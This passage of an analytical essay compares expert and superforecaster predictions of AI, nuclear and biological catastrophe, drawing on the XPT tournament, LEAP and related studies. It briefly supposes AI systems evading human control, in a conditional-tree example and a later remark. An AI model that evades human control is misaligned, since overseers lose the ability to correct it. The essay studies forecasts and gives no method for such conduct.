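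Blake put the risk at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR made the finding, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to only 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If METR did not make the finding, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points. Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the institute combined into 22%. Using that combined probability, they should expect to end up about one point closer, which is about 5% of their original disagreement.

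That point comes from combining Blake's probability with Yael's. If Yael uses only her own 31.5%, the average of her two possible future estimates is the 22.9% she holds now, as it must be if her estimates are consistent. If Blake's 15% is right, her estimate should fall by nearly two percentage points on average. A crux can therefore be expected to narrow a gap only if the two people disagree about how likely it is and at least one of them would change their estimate substantially depending on the answer. The METR question narrows the gap mainly when nothing is found and the concerned group lowers its estimates a little, not because the sceptics raise theirs.

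The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group's estimate would fall to 6% if three of the five safety researchers halved their own estimates, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change theirs at all. Learning the answer would be expected to push the groups further apart. People who respond this way are not necessarily following their own side blindly, because someone whose judgment you trust has probably seen something important if she has changed her mind by 2030. But each group learned less from the other's opinions than it might have, because it had already discounted them.

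Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate if the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required tests of AI systems before their release. Participants disagreed about the effect of explosive growth. When asked about a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15%, ten said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

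None of the strongest cruxes appears to have resolved. The METR question cannot resolve negatively until the end of 2030, and it is not yet known what superforecasters will think that year. One weaker crux has essentially been met, since AI systems have now solved many new mathematics problems. The sceptics considered this more likely than the concerned group did, but it should barely change either group's estimate of the risk.

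The collaboration's evidence against short-term disagreement as the explanation is fairly good but not conclusive, because better questions may exist and the wording of questions mattered. For example, both groups thought instrumental convergence was important, but a question about demonstrating it in experiments had no value for the median person in either group, partly because participants expected weak demonstrations to count.

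### Conditional trees

Participants forecast each crux separately, so their answers don't show how several surprises together would change their forecasts. AI Conditional Trees, a related Forecasting Research Institute project, uses AI experts' forecasts to arrange such questions into a tree of conditional probabilities meant to be as informative as possible about AI risk. The collaboration's organisers also considered cruxes these experts had proposed.

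In a small tree, for example, a forecaster might give a 20% chance that AI systems evade human control in a serious incident by 2030. She gives a 50% chance that governments will fail to respond by 2035 if that happens, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. She then estimates the risk of catastrophe at the end of each branch.

| Incident by 2030? | Governments fail by 2035? | Chance of this branch | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to the total |
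|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Yes | No | 10% | 4% | 0.4% |
| No | Yes | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| No | No | 72% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Her overall estimate is about 3%. An incident alone would raise it to 12%, and an incident followed by government failure would raise it to 20%. If neither happened, it would fall to 0.3%, close to the superforecasters' median in the XPT. Two events together can therefore distinguish the worried forecaster from the calm one much better than either event alone.

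A tree can also help two people find where they disagree. They may agree on the chance of an incident and the risk at the end of each branch, but disagree about whether governments would respond. However, a tree requires many judgments, since five yes-or-no questions produce 32 branches, and many of these describe worlds that nobody has thought about carefully. If only experts filled in the tree, it would show what they are uncertain about, but not why sceptics disagree with them.

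### The next thousand years

The groups may have disagreed about the more distant future rather than the next few years. Rosenberg and colleagues found surprising agreement on some long-range questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen.

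The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. The last few tasks might be the hardest to automate, as with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and AI would need physical abilities to gain power over resources in the physical world. People might also choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave that outcome a 20% chance by 2100, while the concerned group gave it 4%.

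At one participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a broader set of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| Median chance that AI causes at least one of these harms | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
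| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous, and Rodriguez thought this meant that both groups had reason to take similar precautions. The forecasts only partly support Karger's conclusion, because the question about a longer period also included less extreme harms. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but for the broader set of harms by the same date it was less than five times as high. Extending the period then reduced the ratio to 1.3. Measured as a ratio, most of the agreement came from including less extreme harms rather than from extending the period.

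In percentage points, though, the broader definition widened the gap, and only the longer period narrowed it. The sceptics were not confident that AI would turn out well. They mainly doubted that it would wipe out humanity, or come close, this century. Even for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the median sceptic gave a 1% chance by 2100 and the median concerned participant gave 32%.

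The agreement over 1,000 years deserves less weight than the rest. Nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead, and people may choose figures like 30% or 40% when they have little idea.

### Different expectations about change

Rosenberg and colleagues also trace the dispute to assumptions that go beyond AI. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence before expecting anything as sudden as extinction. The concerned group reasoned from the spread of humans, which drove many large mammals extinct, and expected something similar once AI was much more capable than people. As with the reference classes for extinction, nothing in the record settles which starting point is right.

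The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that the concerned participants may be making an exception for a theory they like, unless they also trust long arguments on other subjects.

Another reader thought the difference came from the positions themselves. Nobody has ever built a superhuman AI, so a sceptic can point to history, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain why it will happen. This seems right, but a third reader replied that it doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable. He thought that if such an argument failed to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, it was probably not strong enough. That is a reasonable presumption against the concerned group, though it would be more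 persuasive if the sceptics' good records included predictions of abrupt technological change.

Karger sees significant evidence for only two explanations: differences in long-term expectations and differences in worldview. I think the evidence for worldview is weaker, because it comes mostly from how 22 people explained themselves in one debate, and people with opposite conclusions will naturally describe opposite principles. The institute proposes checking whether the same people differ over theoretical arguments in other debates, and whether people who trust such arguments make better or worse forecasts. If the concerned participants were as hard to convince by theory on other subjects as the other side, differences in worldview could not explain much of the gap.

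## Which group has been more accurate so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's short-run questions had known answers. They covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. In the scores the Forecasting Research Institute published that September, superforecasters were almost level with experts answering questions in their own fields.

The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations of individual forecasters' accuracy. That difference would move an average forecaster from the 50th percentile to about the 57th, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

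Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Some of the participants' lead may reflect effort more than ability, since they had months to look things up and share what they found.

### Simple rules and the median

Individual participants were no more accurate than two rules that require no judgment, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

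On questions like these, a crude rule can beat a good forecaster by luck. If ten unrelated events each have a 5% chance of happening, there is about a 60% chance that none of them will happen. In that case, someone who gave them all 0%, as the no-change rule does, will score better than a forecaster who correctly said 5%. The no-change rule also puts the probability of human extinction at zero, so its good record on short-term questions is no reason to trust it on that one.

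Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend.

### The AI questions

The two groups tied overall but differed clearly on AI. Both underestimated how well AI systems would do on four tests, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

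| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

By Bayes' rule, each ratio measures how strongly that result favors the experts' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios and get about 65 to 1. The experts would have given all four results together a 1 in 500 chance, and the superforecasters 1 in 32,000. Someone who initially thought the two pictures equally likely would end up 98% confident in the experts'.

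But the four results were not independent. Much the same improvement in language models raised all the scores, so a forecaster who missed it on one question was likely to miss it on all four. If the four results count as one surprise, the evidence is worth only between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and the same person would end up between 68% and 79% confident. Counting the three benchmarks as one surprise and the Olympiad as a second gives between 8 to 1 and 13 to 1. This seems a reasonable middle estimate, though nobody has measured how much the surprises overlapped.

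The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress. If the groups did equally well on those, these four results exaggerate the experts' lead.

### Climate technology

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

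This suggests that the experts may have been more accurate on AI only because specialists expect fast progress in their own technology, whatever it is, and AI happened to progress fast. Two technologies are too few to establish such a tendency, and the climate and AI experts were mostly different people. Still, general optimism about technology would have produced the same pattern of accurate and inaccurate forecasts as real insight into AI.

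### Earlier contests on AI benchmarks

In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt began a series of contests to predict AI scores on MATH, MMLU and similar tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that forecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, while the Hypermind forecasts were still too low. The paper calls the Hypermind forecasters superforecasters, but they may not have come from the Good Judgment Project.

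*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports, by contrast, that the experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. However, the sentence it quotes from Steinhardt mentions only forecasters, so it does not support that ranking. The contests are good evidence that both groups underestimated progress, but weaker evidence about which did so more, at least in the first year.

### Todd's scorecard

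More recent forecasts have also turned out too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares about eighteen months of progress with what various groups had expected. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and is on the forecasting panel that supplied many of the figures.

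| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
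| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers surveyed in 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd had given the last of these a 7% chance by the end of 2027. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. He blames some of his errors on often forecasting something halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also failed to see that on a steady exponential trend, a test score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%.

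The underlying forecasts support most of his ranking, but not his placing of superforecasters beside the public. They come from LEAP, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), experts expected much faster progress than the public did, but significantly less than company leaders did. Superforecasters and experts differed on few questions, and when they did, the experts usually expected more progress. The superforecaster sample is also fairly small. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), on AI in science, had 58 superforecasters, compared with 277 experts and 1,022 members of the public.

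"Almost everyone" is also too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a separate survey, in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use.

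The timing of Todd's comparison also favours his conclusion. In October, he scored forecasts for the end of 2026. Forecasts that were too low could already have been shown wrong by then, but those that were too high could not be until December. This may explain why he found so few overestimates, but it cannot explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath.

Todd's rule for company leaders is that whatever they expect in six months will happen in six to eighteen months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show a worse record, since only one of the five predictions it had settled by August had come true. The misses included a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site is anonymous and picks the most attention-grabbing predictions. It also counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a miss,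 so its tally is compatible with Todd's rule.

### Specialists and generalists over 25 years

All these forecasts ran for a few years at most. Older long-range forecasts are hard to score, as Open Philanthropy found, because many are vague and others depend on data that nobody collects any more. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rare set that can be scored. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last of these questions resolved in 2022.

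Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly more accurate than well-educated generalists. On a Brier scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the specialists averaged 0.034 and the generalists 0.057. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. On questions about borders, however, the specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 to the generalists' 0.092.

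A plausible reason is that building a nuclear bomb takes years of technical work, which someone who understands enrichment can recognise early, while border changes depend on wars and political crises. AI capabilities look more like the bomb case, but how people and AI systems will use them may be more like the border case.

The samples were small, with only 4 proliferation specialists among the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 among the 34 in 1997. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status, so the statistical tests are weaker evidence than their more than one hundred combinations of country and period suggest. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of working.

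Over shorter periods, specialists have a weaker record. Tetlock's earlier research found that experts struggled to beat people from other fields at forecasts of one to five years, and often did no better than base rates. The best-known comparison is weak evidence against specialists. Superforecasters are said to have been 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts with access to secret information. But the analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, and nobody knows how well its prices reflected the views of people who knew the subject. Some analysts may also have trusted information too much because it was secret.

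### Forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. This question is the closest in his data to a forecast of extinction, because it concerns a disaster that had not happened since 1945.

| Years from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

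Nobody used one in the first 25 years, so the specialists scored better. The two groups' estimates for the rest of the century are nearly the same, so the specialists' better record gives no reason to raise or lower our estimate for that period.

The generalists' figures seem to rise too slowly. At a constant yearly risk, their 18% chance over 25 years becomes about 55% over 100 years. The specialists' 11% becomes 37%, close to the 40% they gave. This fits the wider finding that proliferation specialists were better at working out how risk builds up over time.

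The proliferation specialists were the less worried group, whereas the XPT's nuclear experts were more worried than its superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate dangers that make their own field look important, but found the opposite here. It would therefore be unfair to discount the XPT's AI experts merely because they study AI.

Until a rare disaster happens, the forecasters who gave it the lowest probability have the best record, even if they badly underestimated the risk. If someone had used a nuclear weapon between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73.

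For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by −ln(p) when an event to which she gave probability p happens. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it a 0.1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.998, barely worse than the 0.980 for someone who gave it 1%. Their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 4.6, so the logarithmic score gives forecasters a much stronger reason not to round a small risk down to zero.

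### From benchmarks to extinction

Neither scoring rule helps much if the disaster never happens. Survival to 2100 would barely favour the superforecasters' estimate over the AI experts', with a likelihood ratio of 0.974. If we could apply the 65 to 1 ratio in the experts' favour from the AI questions directly to extinction, a century of survival would reduce it only to about 63 to 1, and it would take about 157 such centuries to cancel it.

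Forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be a slightly better test. The experts put the probability at 12% and the superforecasters at 2.13%, so if no catastrophe occurred, that would favour the superforecasters by about 1.1 to 1.

But the evidence from the benchmarks doesn't carry over directly to forecasts of extinction from AI, which combine the chance that AI becomes powerful enough with the chance that it then kills everyone. Scores on MATH bear mainly on the first of these. In the survey after the XPT, the superforecasters put the risk at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, while the experts put it at 6%. A superforecaster convinced by the benchmarks that AGI was coming by then would therefore have a reason to raise their forecast from about 0.2% to 1%. The remaining sixfold difference is about what AI would do, and no resolved question has tested that.

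Forecasters who are wrong about capabilities can still be right about consequences. Todd reports that most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This slightly supports the superforecasters' caution, but it is not strong evidence about extinction, since a dangerous technology could have little economic effect in its first few years.

Individual participants' scores don't help either. The Forecasting Research Institute found that all the correlations between these scores and estimates of the long-run risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

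This rules out a strong link between accuracy and worry, but not a modest one. With a hundred or so forecasters, a correlation must be nearly 0.2 to be statistically significant. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, which makes a real link look weaker. If half the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as about 0.14. Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret, because most questions had little to do with how a disaster would unfold.

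### What the 2030 questions can show

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he hasn't.

Some of the other questions come closer to measuring consequences. They cover the share of adults in rich countries who are working or looking for work, the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services, and whether nuclear weapons cause significant casualties. Both groups expected about two public health emergencies that each kill at least 10,000 people by 2030, so the result can show whether they were right but can hardly show which group was more accurate.

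The climate questions will help test the explanation that experts simply expect fast progress. It will look stronger if they are again too hopeful about hydrogen and carbon capture while AI keeps exceeding their forecasts, and weaker if they have become more accurate about both.

The 2030 results will also let the institute test whether people who were accurate over three years remain accurate over eight. A strong link would be some reason to trust short-run records further into the future, though a gap of seventy years would remain.

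## Do experts and superforecasters disagree as much in other studies?

The XPT found that experts and superforecasters disagreed about AI, but it drew on one set of volunteers, who finished just before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked other experts and superforecasters related questions, mostly in surveys without debates. The two groups now give nearly the same answers about the pace of AI progress, but they still disagree widely about large-scale nuclear war.

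### AI progress in LEAP

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the largest of these surveys, LEAP, in which 339 experts from industry, academia and policy and about 60 superforecasters answer the same questions. In the first three waves, in 2025, the superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from the experts on 69% of forecasts about AI progress. They expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. A test with only about 60 superforecasters can miss a moderate difference, so the groups probably agreed on fewer than 69% of the forecasts. Some differences were large. The median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%.

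The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found a similar pattern that winter, though individuals still disagreed widely. On a test of hard programming problems, the median expert forecast a top score of 33% by the end of 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters forecast at least 60%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though one reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems.

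By spring 2026, superforecasters had closed about half of their gap with experts on AI's expected impact. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. It had asked the same question nine months earlier, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. Dropouts could have explained the change in the XPT, but they can't here because the comparison covers only people who answered twice.

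The superforecasters' median dates are now slightly earlier than the experts'.

| Question, April–May 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Year AGI exists, if it exists before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 |

In the XPT, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI 14 years later than the median expert. The XPT and LEAP use different definitions, so the dates themselves aren't comparable. LEAP defines AGI as commercially available AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the non-physical tasks of every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. LEAP counts AGI as existing once most panelists agree that it does.

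The first row also leaves out the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The median member of each group gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by then. Someone with the median superforecaster's answers would therefore give only a 40% chance (80% × 50%) of AGI by 2047.

Although the superforecasters expected powerful AI soon, about 70% of them thought its effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of the experts.

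### Disputes over LEAP's summaries

LEAP gave its panelists three scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of LEAP panelists would choose each one, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality. In the slow scenario AI is a useful assistant, and in the rapid one it compresses years of research into days or weeks and writes prize-worthy novels. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. LEAP's first report misdescribed this figure, one of its best-known results, as the chance the average expert gave that scenario of happening.

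Readers raised two objections. Panelists had to choose one of the three scenarios, so the closest match might not be close. And a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 20% for a scenario she considers impossible. The institute accepted the criticism and, in November 2025, corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

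Another complaint came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's summary of a later wave made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI systems overtaking them at forecasting, while the full report was more nuanced. The company has a commercial interest in whether AI systems overtake superforecasters, but both disputes are still a reason to check the wording of a LEAP question before quoting the headline.

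### AI catastrophe in LEAP

In May and June 2026, the panel forecast AI disasters of two very different sizes. The smaller was an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster gives this a 70% chance, higher than the median expert's 62% and the public's 35%.

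The larger was a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow until 2030, the median expert puts the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute's summary gives these medians for experts only, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters have caught up with them here too.

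The threshold is essentially the same as the XPT's, but the 2% and 10% aren't directly comparable with the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave for 2100, because each LEAP figure is conditional on a particular scenario and the 12% is not. A forecaster's overall estimate is the average of her estimates for the scenarios, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For example, someone who gives slow, moderate and rapid progress equal chances, and puts the risk at 2%, 4% and 10%, has an overall estimate of about 5.3%. The 23% from LEAP's first wave can't be used as the weight for the rapid scenario, because it is a share of votes.

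If the estimate for the moderate scenario lies between the other two, the overall figure should be below 10% whatever the weights. The typical LEAP expert therefore seems less worried than the typical AI expert in the XPT, probably because LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers, while many of the XPT's had ties to effective altruism. The XPT's participants had also spent months on the subject and had read a list of earlier estimates. I suspect the gap would have been smaller if LEAP's experts had taken part in the XPT, but how much smaller depends on the missing weights.

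The superforecasters' estimates may have risen since then. After the XPT, they put the risk of extinction at 1% given AGI by 2070. If they still do, a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 would imply a risk of at least 0.4%, almost double their overall estimate at the time. They may instead have decided that AGI is less dangerous than they thought, in which case earlier timelines would leave their estimate unchanged.

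### Nuclear war

Only about a dozen nuclear specialists took part in the XPT. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on the study's two surveys. The experts' median estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. A sample of the US public said 10%.

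| Event | Study | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity by 2030 | XPT | 1% | 0.5% | 2 |
| The same by 2050 | XPT | 3.4% | 1.825% | 1.9 |
| The same by 2100 | XPT | 8% | 4% | 2 |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045 | 2024 study | 5% | 1% | 5 |

The gap is wider in the 2024 study, mostly because of the superforecasters' forecasts. The 2024 superforecasters gave a 1% chance of a war that kills 10 million people by 2045. Those in the XPT had given a 1.825% chance of one that kills 800 million by 2050, or about 1.3% when adjusted for the shorter period. The XPT figure is higher even though the smaller disaster is much easier to imagine. The experts were more consistent, giving 5% for the smaller disaster in 2024 and 3.4% for the larger one in the XPT.

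The two samples of superforecasters contained different people, and the XPT took place in the first months of the war in Ukraine, when nuclear threats were in the news. Even so, superforecasters' median forecast for a rare disaster evidently depends on who answers and when, and can be off by a factor of two or more.

Both groups thought about the causes of nuclear war in similar ways. The median participant thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median expert gave such a conflict a 5% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1.8%. If the tripling applies to both groups, the experts' risk given a conflict is 15%, so the conflict contributes 5% × 15% = 0.75 percentage points to their total. It contributes about 0.05 points to the superforecasters' total. Without these contributions, the experts' estimate is still more than four times the superforecasters'.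 The groups also largely agreed about remedies. The experts thought six policies together would halve the risk, and the superforecasters thought they would cut it by 42%.

So they agreed fairly well about what would raise or lower the risk, and by what proportion, but not about how high the risk is. I read this as a disagreement about base rates. There has been no nuclear attack since 1945, and a forecaster can attribute that to successful deterrence or to luck.

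Williams and colleagues caution that most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, apart from a sizeable number of experts from South Asia, and that very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

### Biological risk from language models

Experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about biological risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The institute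 describes the superforecasters' results as similar.

In a smaller exercise, six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. The two groups' medians were also similar, though groups this small could easily agree by chance. The paper suggests that AI able to help many more science graduates make dangerous pathogens and plan attacks could raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%.

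Both groups were badly wrong about when AI would reach the virology threshold. Most participants expected it to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model reached the threshold by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

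If people had meant their conditional forecasts literally, the typical estimate should have risen to about 1.5% once o3 passed the threshold, but apparently it didn't. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists that began after o3 had passed. Their median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The event was slightly broader, since $1 trillion of damage also counted, and the respondents were different people, so no one necessarily failed to update as they had said they would. But people are often less impressed by a test once a machine has passed it. The cruxes in the debate over AI extinction also rely on conditional forecasts.

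The survey was mainly meant to test who could predict the results of a real experiment. In the experiment, Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models.

| Share of novices who complete the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
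|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were much closer, and the biosecurity experts fell in between. The virologists expected language models to add about 10 percentage points (the difference between the columns) and the superforecasters about 8, but the models added nothing detectable. So the superforecasters were mainly better at predicting how badly novices do in a laboratory, and hardly better at predicting what AI would contribute. With such small groups, the differences between them were not statistically significant, although the ranking was the same in more than three quarters of the researchers' resampling tests.

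Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters returned and learned the experiment's results and each other's forecasts. The median risk of an outbreak fell slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%, and Parry and colleagues report that the forecasts now lay in a notably narrower range. The XPT produced no comparable narrowing on AI extinction. Because the forecasters received both pieces of information at once, they may have converged in response to the experiment's results, or they may have adjusted toward the group's forecasts.

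### Disagreement about progress and about consequences

People can disagree about AI's effects because they expect different rates of progress or because they expect different effects from the same progress. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tried to measure how much each contributes in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Each person gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then made economic forecasts, both overall and for each scenario.

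Forecasters can disagree about economic growth because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about what it would do to the economy. Suppose Ann and Ben both expect growth of 2% a year without rapid progress and 4% with it. If Ann gives rapid progress a 20% chance and Ben gives it 40%, their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 2.8%. Now suppose they both give it a 30% chance and still expect 2% without it, but Ann expects 3% with it and Ben expects 8%. Their overall forecasts are then 2.3% and 3.8%. A variance decomposition estimates how much of the spread in a group's forecasts comes from each kind of disagreement. Among the experts, most of the disagreement about the long-run economy came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do.

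Differences between the groups were small compared with differences within them. The median person in every group expected annual growth of 2.5%. For the rapid scenario, experts forecast growth of about 4% and expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050.

The method probably overstates how much of the disagreement is about AI's effects. The scenarios stop at 2030, while the long-run forecasts go to 2050. If Ann thinks AI will stall after 2030 and Ben thinks it will keep accelerating, they disagree about progress, but the decomposition counts this as a disagreement about effects. The decomposition also concerns the economy, so nobody has to judge whether AI might escape human control.

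The result does agree with what the XPT's participants said afterwards. Even assuming AGI by 2070, the experts' estimate of extinction was six times the superforecasters'. LEAP's wave on benefits is also consistent with it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The superforecasters' forecasts differ less between the two scenarios. They may expect any given level of AI to change the world less, for good or ill, which is different from being optimistic about safety.

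### Other groups' estimates

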